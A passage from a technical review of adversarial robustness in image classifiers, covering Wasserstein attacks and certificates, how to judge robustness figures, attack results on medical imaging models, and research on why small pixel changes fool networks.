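Noise on the flows does less damage than independent noise on the pixels because whatever one pixel loses, its neighbor gains. Within a square of 10 by 10 pixels, these exchanges cancel out, and only the 40 flows across the edge affect the total brightness. With independent pixel noise, all 100 noise values would affect that total.

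On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, which covers moving less than a quarter of an average pixel's brightness to a neighboring pixel. The exact attacks of Wu and colleagues needed a radius of 0.005, about 22 times as large, to make an undefended network misclassify nearly all the images it had classified correctly.

On MNIST, the median radius at which Wong and colleagues' attack fooled the smoothed model was about a hundred times the certified radius. Levine and Feizi said this gap showed a need for both better certificates and better attacks. Since later attacks were much stronger, the model's true robustness is probably closer to the certified radius than this test suggested. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied smoothing to time series. Smoothing improved accuracy somewhat against small attacks but gave no reasonable defense at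 a distance of about 0.06.

### Combining the two bounds

Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 images before any attack. PGD leaves 550 correct. A second attack, run on those 550, leaves 510. A certificate for the same model and budget covers 300.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 100 |
| Fooled by one of the attacks | 390 |
| Neither fooled nor certified | 210 |
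| Certified correct | 300 |

Robust accuracy on these images is between 30% and 51%. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better certificate could raise the lower bound.

The two bounds can be very close. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its robustness is undecided for fewer than 1% of the images. The gap is usually much wider for larger images and networks.

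### Reading a robustness claim

A reader can often judge a published figure from a few details of the test:

- Budget and units. A budget of 8 usually means 8/255, but L2 figures vary more. Athalye and colleagues report the root mean square change per pixel value, so their 0.05 on a 299 by 299 color image is an ordinary L2 norm of about 26.
- Preprocessing. Many programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 0.03 on the rescaled values is only 0.0075 on the original scale, or about two gray levels instead of eight. The attack should also take into account any cropping, compression or noise removal that is part of the model.
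- Steps, losses and restarts. Accuracy should have stopped falling by the last step. A single PGD run with cross-entropy is weak evidence for a model that its developers call robust.
- Test size. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, a measured accuracy of 51% has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way. With 100 images, the margin is about 10 points.
- Which images the tester attacked. Some researchers attack only images that the model classifies correctly at first. In the example of 1,000 images, 510 survivors are 51% of the whole test set but 57% of the 900 correct ones, so the same result looks better if the report leaves out the model's ordinary mistakes.

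## What have these attacks revealed about medical image classifiers?

Medical image classifiers with ordinary training usually fail when an attacker can change each pixel by a few gray levels, a difference too small for a person to see. The smallest change that would be enough is less certain. When each pixel can change by at most about one gray level, published accuracies for two-category tasks range from zero to more than 80%. The models differ, but some of the attacks were also weak.

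### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) was an early study that used adversarial examples to compare medical models. The researchers trained three networks to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into ten categories, on half of a collection of 1,300 images. They then tested each network on adversarial examples generated using separately trained networks. The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest boundary between categories) and a saliency attack (which changes the most influential pixels). For comparison, they added random noise that left the images about as similar to the originals as the attacks did.

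| Network | Clean | Random noise | Attacked, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

Inception-v4 and MobileNet had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but their average accuracy under attack differed by 7 points. The results also varied widely by attack. FGSM reduced MobileNet's accuracy to between 21% and 34%, while the other two attacks left it at 66% or more. These were all transfer attacks, so white-box attacks would probably have reduced accuracy further.

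### Failure at one gray level

Ma, Niu and colleagues then reported white-box results in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (preprint 2019, journal article 2021). They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further for three yes-or-no tasks that Finlayson and colleagues had used. The tasks were to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, chest X-rays for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), and skin images for melanoma.

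All the attacks were untargeted. BIM took 40 steps of ε/40, and PGD took 20 steps of ε/10 from a random start. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, accuracy was:

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The skin test set had 533 images, of which the model classified 467 correctly before any attack. The figures for attacked skin images are consistent with counting only those 467. The model still classified 140 of them (30.0%) correctly after the FGSM attack, which is 26% of the whole test set.

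Ma and colleagues also trained chest X-ray models with three and four categories by adding images of masses and nodules. With a budget of only 0.3/255, the models with more categories did worse:

| Attack | Two categories | Three categories | Four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| FGSM | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| BIM | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

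At a perturbation size of 1/255, BIM and PGD reduced the accuracy of all three models to zero. Part of the pattern is unsurprising, since an untargeted attacker has more wrong answers to choose from when there are more categories, and the larger models were also less accurate on unaltered images.

### Detecting the altered images

The same attacks left clear traces in the network's deep features, here the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Ma and colleagues trained detectors to use these features to tell altered images from unaltered ones. They measured the detectors' success by AUC, the probability that an altered image gets a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one.

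A random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected adversarial images with an AUC of at least 98.6% for every attack on all three tasks. A detector that measures how close an image's features are to those of training images in the same category reached at least 99.3%. Another, based on the distances between neighboring images' features, was less consistent, ranging from 64.8%, against FGSM on skin images, to 99.6%. According to Ma and colleagues, such detectors often stay below 80% against some attacks on natural photographs.

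One explanation is that the attacks shift the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image. The features of an unaltered medical image are simple and occupy a small area, so this disturbance stands out.

Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD images also recognized images from the other attacks, with an AUC of 100% in every case. This was an easier test because the detectors had already been trained on every unaltered image in it, and only the method of altering the images was new. A detector is also a weaker safeguard against an attacker who knows about it and can try to fool both it and the classifier.

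### Are medical models easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical models are much easier to attack than models for natural images. BIM and PGD usually needed perturbations of less than 1/255 on medical images, whereas, according to their paper, attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet often need more than 8/255.

However, the second figure is for targeted attacks on models with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which are harder than untargeted attacks on a two-category model. Untargeted attacks on photographs need much less than 8/255. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps of 1/255 to fool an undefended ImageNet network, which changes no pixel by more than three gray levels. With steps that large, they could not tell whether less than one gray level would have been enough. A fair comparison would run the same untargeted attack, with the same fine steps, on medical and natural-image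 models with the same number of categories.

The chest X-ray model is also a poor example of a medical classifier. Its accuracy was 94%, but its clean AUC was only 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This suggests that nearly all the test images came from one category, so the model could be right most of the time while barely distinguishing healthy lungs from collapsed ones. The retina and skin models, with AUCs of 82% and 79%, are better evidence.

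Later tests of the same three tasks gave very different results for two of them. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, also trained ResNet-50 models and attacked them with PGD. The skin model was about as fragile as Ma and colleagues', with accuracy falling from 90.5% to zero by a budget of 0.01 (2.6 gray levels). The retina model lost only about 3% at that budget, and the pneumothorax model still had 80.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.32 (82 gray levels).

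True robustness of that kind is implausible in a model with no special training. A second version of the pneumothorax model, with an added attention layer, also ended at exactly 80.5%. Both versions would do so if they gave every image the same answer and that answer was correct for 80.5% of the images. Another network design with the attention layer, attacked on the same task, did worse than random guessing at budgets just above 0.00125. The high figure therefore probably reflects how the model was trained or attacked, rather than a property of chest X-rays that protects them from attack.

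### The survey benchmark

The survey by Dong and colleagues includes a benchmark that applies the same attacks to several tasks. They trained ResNet-18, a relatively small network, on 960 retinal photographs and 2,000 skin images. Each image type had a two-category task and one with more categories. They attacked the models with PGD, using 20 steps of 1/255, and with AutoAttack. The standard version of AutoAttack needs at least four categories, so three of the four tasks presumably required a modified version.

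| Budget and attack | Retina, 2 categories | Retina, 4 categories | Skin, 2 categories | Skin, 3 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% | 60.0% |
| 1/255, PGD | 21.3% | 12.5% | 38.4% | 8.9% |
| 1/255, AutoAttack | 12.8% | 6.7% | 36.9% | 8.5% |
| 4/255, PGD | 1.7% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 4/255, AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| 8/255, PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
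| 8/255, AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

At 1/255, these models did noticeably better than those of Ma and colleagues. A weak attack can't fully explain the gap, because the two-category skin model also kept 36.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two studies used different networks and very different amounts of data (Ma and colleagues trained on 75,397 retinal images), so we can't tell from them which difference matters. At 8/255, their results are close.

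On the two-category skin task, accuracy under PGD rose slightly when the perturbation budget increased from 4/255 to 8/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with a larger budget, so the increase was a sign that the PGD results were unreliable. Under AutoAttack, the model classified only 1.6% of images correctly at 8/255, compared with 12.8% under PGD.

As in Ma and colleagues' study, the attacks generally did more damage to models with more categories. According to the survey, most medical defenses have aimed at two-category diagnosis, which is easier to protect.

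### Chest X-rays with many possible diseases

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so a clinical model often scores each one separately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 earlier studies and found that each used only one chest X-ray dataset and that nine considered only two categories.

For their own tests, the researchers used models with 18 disease labels. Six shared the DenseNet-121 design but were trained on different collections of X-rays. The researchers attacked each of these with 25 steps of PGD at 1/255 and checked how often the highest-scoring disease was correct. On images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), accuracy under this white-box attack ranged from 1.6% to 13.8%. They concluded that earlier reports of a 100% success rate were far from true.

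Several of their own results suggest instead that the attack was too weak:

- When the budget rose from 0.5/255 to 4/255, accuracy on the highest-scoring disease went up, from 3.8% to 8.1%. Ghamizi and colleagues themselves suspect that 25 steps were too few.
- A model trained on several datasets combined had 4.8% accuracy under the white-box attack but 2.3% on adversarial examples made on the NIH-trained model. A white-box attacker could have used those same examples.
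- The NIH-trained model's accuracy fell from 13.8% to 2.7% when the researchers steered the attack toward diseases that rarely occur together with the model's original answer. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, should do at least as well.

The evidence that the choice of test images matters is stronger. Under the same attack, the NIH-trained model was right about the top disease for 13.8% of NIH images, 34.4% of images from a second collection and 3.3% from a third. Testing on a single dataset can therefore give a misleading picture of a model, even if the attack and the budget stay the same.

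The survey benchmark includes a similar task with 14 chest diseases and reports AUC. PGD reduced a ResNet-18's AUC from 71.0% to 23.3% with a perturbation limit of 1/255, and to 11.7% with a limit of 8/255. Both attacks pushed the AUC well below 50%, which means the model usually scored images with a disease lower than images without it.

### Outlining organs and lesions

Segmentation models classify every pixel, for example as "lesion" or "background", to trace the outline of an organ or a tumor. Researchers usually score them by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's region and the correct region, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

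Paschali and colleagues attacked three networks that label the structures in brain MRI scans, using a method designed to change the labels of many pixels at once. They again made the adversarial examples on separately trained networks. U-Net and DenseNet had almost the same Dice score on unaltered scans, 0.862 and 0.861, but under attack U-Net fell to an average of 0.453 and DenseNet only to 0.667, a difference in robustness that the clean scores did not show.

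Dong and colleagues ran white-box PGD against U-Nets that outline skin lesions and lungs. With the Dice score itself as the loss, the results were:

| Budget | Skin lesions | Lungs in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.988 |
| 1/255 | 0.663 | 0.807 |
| 2/255 | 0.450 | 0.610 |
| 4/255 | 0.243 | 0.391 |
| 8/255 | 0.140 | 0.246 |

The decline is more gradual than for most of the classifiers. An attacker has to change the predicted labels of thousands of pixels to spoil an outline, but only one label per image to fool a classifier.

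### Vision-language models

Much recent medical work builds on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. The tests used federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model without sharing patients' images. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends its updates to a central server, which combines them.

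The researchers simulated five hospitals and trained only the final classification layer, leaving CLIP's image network unchanged. They used three sets of small medical images, which showed 11 organs in abdominal CT scans, nine categories of bowel tissue on slides, and eight categories of kidney cells. They compared four ways of combining the hospitals' updates. FedAvg, which averages them, gave the highest accuracy on unattacked images in all three sets.

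The attacks had nominal budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, but BIM and PGD could not use all of that. BIM took ten steps, of 0.0006, 0.001 and 0.003 respectively, so it could never move a pixel by more than 0.006, 0.01 and 0.03. Sorting the FedAvg results by the distance a pixel could really move makes the comparison with FGSM fairer:

| Largest possible change | Attack and nominal budget | CT organs | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells |
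|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.1% | 84.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.006 | BIM, 0.01 | 74.2% | 32.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | FGSM, 0.01 | 66.3% | 28.5% | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | BIM, 0.03 | 62.8% | 19.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | FGSM, 0.03 | 56.3% | 19.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.03 | BIM, 0.05 | 48.7% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

BIM is stronger than FGSM on all three image sets when the two are compared at equal distances from the original images. FGSM at 0.01 appears to beat BIM on the CT and bowel images when they are compared by nominal budget. PGD gave results close to BIM's. At a nominal budget of 0.05, it reduced accuracy to 49.1% on CT images, 12.4% on bowel tissue and 0.0% on kidney cells. Attacks that used the whole budget would probably have lowered the CT and bowel figures further.

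Fime and colleagues counted a change as invisible if the altered image scored at least 0.85 on a standard measure of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. Changes of 0.01 met this threshold on all three sets, changes of 0.03 missed it on the kidney cells, and changes of 0.05 missed it on every set. The weakest setting is therefore the most relevant to hidden attacks, and even at that setting the kidney-cell model was almost always wrong.

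The other three ways of combining updates produced much more fragile models. On CT images, PGD at the weakest setting left them with 0.8% to 5.6% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for FedAvg.

When the researchers retrained the whole of CLIP on the CT images, one of the study's models kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD at the strongest setting, without ever having trained on attacked images. A failed attack is a more likely explanation than real robustness, because the ordinarily trained classifiers of Dong and colleagues were right on at most 12.8% of images under PGD at 8/255, or about 0.03. Wasserman's pneumothorax model also kept a high accuracy against even larger changes, and that result probably didn't reflect real robustness either. The study also tested two defenses that try to repair an image, or CLIP's internal representation of it, before classification. The paper describes both as partly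 restoring accuracy, but against the weakest PGD attack on CT images, the FedAvg model's accuracy was 77.0% without a defense, 73.8% with one and 21.0% with the other. On kidney cells, the second defense gave exactly 32.07% in all 12 tests of that model, which suggests that the model was assigning every image to the same category.

Other recent studies point the same way but often leave out something a reader needs:

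- *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did well on unaltered images, but under PGD their accuracy fell to about 25–26%.
- In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025), attacks on tissue images had little effect at a budget of 0.01 and reduced accuracy by up to 20% at 0.3, with larger losses on tasks with more categories. The only attack on the images was FGSM. A budget of 0.3 is 77 gray levels, so the modest losses mostly show how weak a single step is at that size.
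- *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single pattern, computed on one tissue-image model, that reduced accuracy on that model and on six others when added to many different images.
- *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) is a better guide to method. It covers seven medical datasets and averages results over five training runs. Its ten PGD steps of ε/4 are enough to cross the whole budget. Even so, the paper calls its results a stress test and warns against reading them as proof of robustness.

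Adversarial attacks can also fool medical imaging software that doesn't make diagnoses. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studies a program that judges the image quality of CT settings in place of a human reader. An invisible gradient-based change of 0.01 was enough to make the program misclassify an image. The paper also tries adversarial training.

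### Wasserstein attacks on clinical images

All of these results come from attacks that limit the change to each pixel or look for the smallest total change. As of December 2026, searches of arXiv, PubMed Central and the web turn up no pixel-level Wasserstein attack on clinical images. Wong and colleagues, and the researchers who improved on their method, ran their tests on handwritten digits and ordinary photographs. The exact attacks of Wu and colleagues defeated an undefended ImageNet network, so an undefended medical classifier of similar design would probably fail too, but nobody appears to have tested this.

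Anyone who tries a Wasserstein attack on CT scans will have to decide what counts as brightness, because the attack can't move negative mass and CT scans record density in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Adding a large enough constant to every pixel removes the negative values but changes the Wasserstein distances. Suppose two neighboring pixels have values of 100 and 300, and the attacker moves 100 from the second to the first. The Wasserstein distance is 0.25, because the attacker moved a quarter of the total. If the tester first adds 400 to both pixels, the same change moves 100 out of 1,200, so the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.083, while the L-infinity distance is still 100.

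### Gray levels in 12-bit and 16-bit scans

L-infinity budgets also need care, because a "gray level" in these studies nearly always means one of the 256 levels of an 8-bit image, and many scanners record more. A 12-bit scan has 4,096 possible values and a 16-bit scan has 65,536. If a program scales the whole range to 0–1, a budget of 1/255 allows a change of 16 levels in the 12-bit scan and 257 in the 16-bit one.

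Programs often map only part of the range. Radiologists view CT scans through a display window, which spreads a chosen range of densities over the available grays and shows everything outside it as black or white. The same budget then allows very different physical changes:

| Range mapped to 0–1 | Change at 1/255 | Change at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Hounsfield units (typical for soft tissue) | 1.6 | 12.5 |
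| 1,500 units (typical for lungs) | 5.9 | 47 |
| 4,095 units (full 12-bit range) | 16 | 128 |

Whether a change is visible depends on the window used to display the image. A change of 128 units may look small when the screen shows the full range, but in the soft-tissue window it covers 82 gray levels, almost a third of the scale from black to white.

The window also affects the attack. If the program clips pixel values to the window before classification, small changes to pixels with values well outside it have no effect, and their gradient is zero.

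Rounding can erase attacks with the smallest budgets. Ma and colleagues' attack at 0.3/255 changes each pixel of an 8-bit image by less than a third of a gray level. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file rounds every pixel back to its original value. A 12-bit file covering the same intensity range could store changes of up to four gray levels within that budget. Results at such small budgets show how sensitive a model is, but an attacker who has to deliver an 8-bit file needs a budget of at least one gray level.

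A tester can make budgets comparable by fixing how images are converted to gray levels before altering them. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), which studies small artificial changes rather than attacks, does this for three collections of chest X-rays, two of which were already in 8-bit form. The researchers converted the third from 16 bits by rescaling the range between the hospital's own window limits to 0–255, and only then altered pixels by up to 20 gray levels. A reader who knows those limits can convert the changes back into the scanner's units.

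## Why can an invisible change overturn a medical classifier's answer?

The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in a score, but not why training produces a score so sensitive to them, or why medical models might be more sensitive than others. One answer is that fragile patterns help predict the diagnosis, so nothing in training discourages the model from using them. Other researchers blame oversized networks, the texture of tissue, or images that look alike but have different labels. A study from 2026 suggests that attacks depend on textures that real scans don't have.

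### Patterns that help but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · f(x) > 0

A robust feature still agrees with the label on average after the attacker has made the most harmful allowed change to each image:

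average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A nonrobust feature is useful on unaltered images but fails this second test. Suppose a pneumonia classifier adds two scores, one for a white patch in the lung and one for a faint pattern spread over all 50,176 pixels. On a typical pneumonia X-ray, the patch scores +0.8 and the pattern +1. Changing each pixel by one gray level might lower the patch score only to +0.75 but the pattern score to −0.97. Ordinary training uses only unaltered images, on which both scores help, so the classifier learns to use both.

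To find out whether real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images with the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Use PGD to alter each training image slightly, for example until the classifier calls a dog a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these relabeled images alone.
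5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

If the attack had added only meaningless noise, the new classifier would learn nothing about real cats. In fact it did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabeled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabeled, fixed target for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

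The random-target version has a loophole, which Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured. Take a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. Random labels have no connection with this feature at first, but the attack moves it slightly toward each new label. That faint link may be enough to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 in the random-target version. (Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%.)

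With fixed targets, all dogs get the same wrong label, so training links robust features to the wrong answer, and they can only lower test accuracy. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% in this version, below chance. The 43.7% result is therefore the better evidence that nonrobust features are useful.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found little robustness at larger budgets. Accuracy was 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained model kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether nonrobust features are truly useful. According to Crawford and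 colleagues, it took this gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a model robust. They disagree, because their measurements suggest that ordinary training still learned nonrobust features from the filtered images.

### The relabeling experiment on medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized medical images. They trained a 16-layer WideResNet from scratch, used 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 to alter the training images it classified correctly, and trained a second network on the altered, relabeled images. They report balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged across categories, because some categories are much more common than others.

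The second network scored well above chance on all five datasets. It scored 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where chance is 50%.

To see how well a model does when it relies mainly on robust features, they also trained networks with TRADES, again at 4/255. Balanced accuracy on unaltered test images was 2 to 12 points lower than with ordinary training. It fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. On PneumoniaMNIST the robust network scored 83.7%, only 2 points more than the network trained on relabeled images.

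Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks and those trained on relabeled images got almost every image wrong. The robust networks kept most of their accuracy:

| Dataset | Images | Robust network, unaltered | Robust network, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Bowel tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
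| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

The robust networks also did better on corrupted test images in four of the five datasets, all except PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and similar effects. Average accuracy on these images rose from 24.9% to 45.8% for PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% for OctMNIST.

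Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' losses under corruption to nonrobust features. The networks trained on relabeled images suffered similar losses, which fits this view. But adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes of every kind, and that alone could help against noise and blur. They also didn't train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. How much adversarial training lowers accuracy may also depend on the training method. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss of AUC on X-rays when the network normalizes real and attacked images separately.

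Goh's objection also applies here. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the second network must be using only nonrobust features, but with random targets some of its accuracy could come from faint traces of robust ones. Repeating the experiment with fixed targets, which for pneumonia means swapping the two labels on every X-ray, would settle this.

The images were 32 by 32 pixels, too small to show much of the fine detail that radiologists rely on. Mouton and colleagues used a single network design, and all the corruptions were artificial, so the results don't show how the networks would perform on scans from another hospital. Repeating the experiment at 8/255 gave the same overall pattern.

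### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Some adversarial examples contain nothing that another network could learn from. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) changed PGD so that each step pushed one network toward a wrong answer while keeping ten similar networks right. At 8/255, the modified attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of the attacks also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target relabeling experiment, accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary PGD and 2.5% with the modified attack.

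Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. The practical question is then which kind an ordinary attack finds. Crawford and colleagues approached it by training four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights. If an attack on the original network barely changed the copies' average output, they classed it as a bug, meaning a quirk of one particular network. The table counts an attack as a bug if that change was less than a tenth of the typical difference between unaltered images of the two categories:

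| Budget | Accuracy under targeted PGD | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Exploiting a bug takes a smaller change than exploiting a useful pattern, so bugs dominate at small budgets. Many medical classifiers fail at one gray level or less, while Mouton and colleagues worked at four, so their experiment may not explain the failures at the smallest budgets. Their percentages also don't transfer directly to hospital images, because a 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, which lets an attacker do more with a single gray level. Measuring the share of bugs on a full-size medical classifier would help fill this gap.

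Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss has a sharp dip around bugs but not around attacks that change useful patterns. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1%. It did not make the useful patterns harder to alter, which still took an average change of about 3 gray levels, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

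### Oversized networks and tissue texture

Ma and colleagues also attributed the fragility of their retina, chest and skin models mainly to the sharpness of the loss. They argued that ResNet-50, which was designed to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, is far too complex for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and that this excess complexity makes the loss rise steeply around each image. They gave a smaller role to the rich texture of tissue, which may draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease.

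Ma and colleagues support both ideas only with plots for a few images. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change affects the loss most, showed larger sensitive areas in some medical images than in photographs. The researchers admit that photographs can have complex textures too. In a middle layer of the network, medical images produced simpler patterns than photographs, and the researchers took this to mean that the task didn't need such a deep network.

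Ma and colleagues then altered images by up to 8 gray levels in two directions, one taken from the network's own gradients and one from those of separately trained networks. The loss rose steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. But any attack that succeeds within one gray level raises the loss steeply over that range, so the plots show the fragility but not its cause. Ma and colleagues never varied the size of the network. They cite Mądry and colleagues for the link between complexity and sharpness, but the wider CIFAR-10 network in that study was slightly more robust than the narrow one, even with ordinary training.

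Researchers could run a controlled test by training one network design at several sizes on the same medical images, with several runs per size and similar accuracy on unaltered images across all the networks. They would attack every network in the same way and repeat the procedure on photographs with the same number of categories. If Ma and colleagues are right, robustness should fall steadily as the network grows, at least on the medical task. Testing the texture explanation would require images whose texture varies while the disease stays the same.

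Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, came closest to such a test. They trained five networks from scratch, ten times each, on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. Clean accuracy was between 95% and 98% for every network. Under 20 steps of PGD, average accuracy was as follows, with budgets apparently in gray levels:

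| Network | Chest X-rays, budget 1 | Skin, budget 0.1 | Retinal scans, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 5 convolutional layers | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest network that performs well enough. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, partly because they picked the attack budgets at which the gap between the best and worst networks was widest. ResNet-8 did best among the ResNets, but there is no consistent trend beyond 20 layers, and on skin images the results of repeated runs varied by more than 10 points for most of the ResNets.

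The largest gap is between the plain network and the ResNets. The plain network's advantage may come from its design, since it lacks a ResNet's shortcut connections and uses filters of 7 by 7 pixels instead of the usual 3 by 3. It is the shallowest of the five networks but not necessarily the smallest, because its five layers contain about 8.5 million weights and an eight-layer ResNet with 3 by 3 filters can have far fewer. After adversarial training the pattern changed again, with ResNet-8 the most robust on X-rays and skin images and ResNet-50 the most robust on retinal scans.

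### Similar images with different labels

The diagnostic task may also be a cause. A small tumor changes the correct label of a breast scan but leaves most of the image unchanged, whereas a photograph of a dog rarely resembles one of a truck. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, use the term "label sharpness" for how similar images in a dataset can be while having different labels. For a two-category dataset, they estimate it as 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels, in a sample of 1,000. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for radiology datasets as for datasets of photographs and digits.

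They trained the same six networks on seven radiology datasets and four natural-image datasets and attacked them all with FGSM. The loss typically rose more on the medical images. This comparison is fairer than Ma and colleagues' because every task had two categories and every model faced the same attack, although FGSM is a weak attack.

The rise in loss was also correlated with label sharpness. At a budget of 1/255, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 depending on the network, and at 8/255 it ranged from 0.18 to 0.58. But with only eleven datasets, another difference between radiology images and photographs could produce a similar correlation, and Konz and Mazurowski say they can't rule out other factors.

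### Attacks that must keep the texture natural

Standard attacks add fine patterns that a scanner would be unlikely to produce. If the attacks succeed only because of this unnatural texture, they should fail when the texture must stay realistic. Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging* by limiting the Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD) between original and attacked images.

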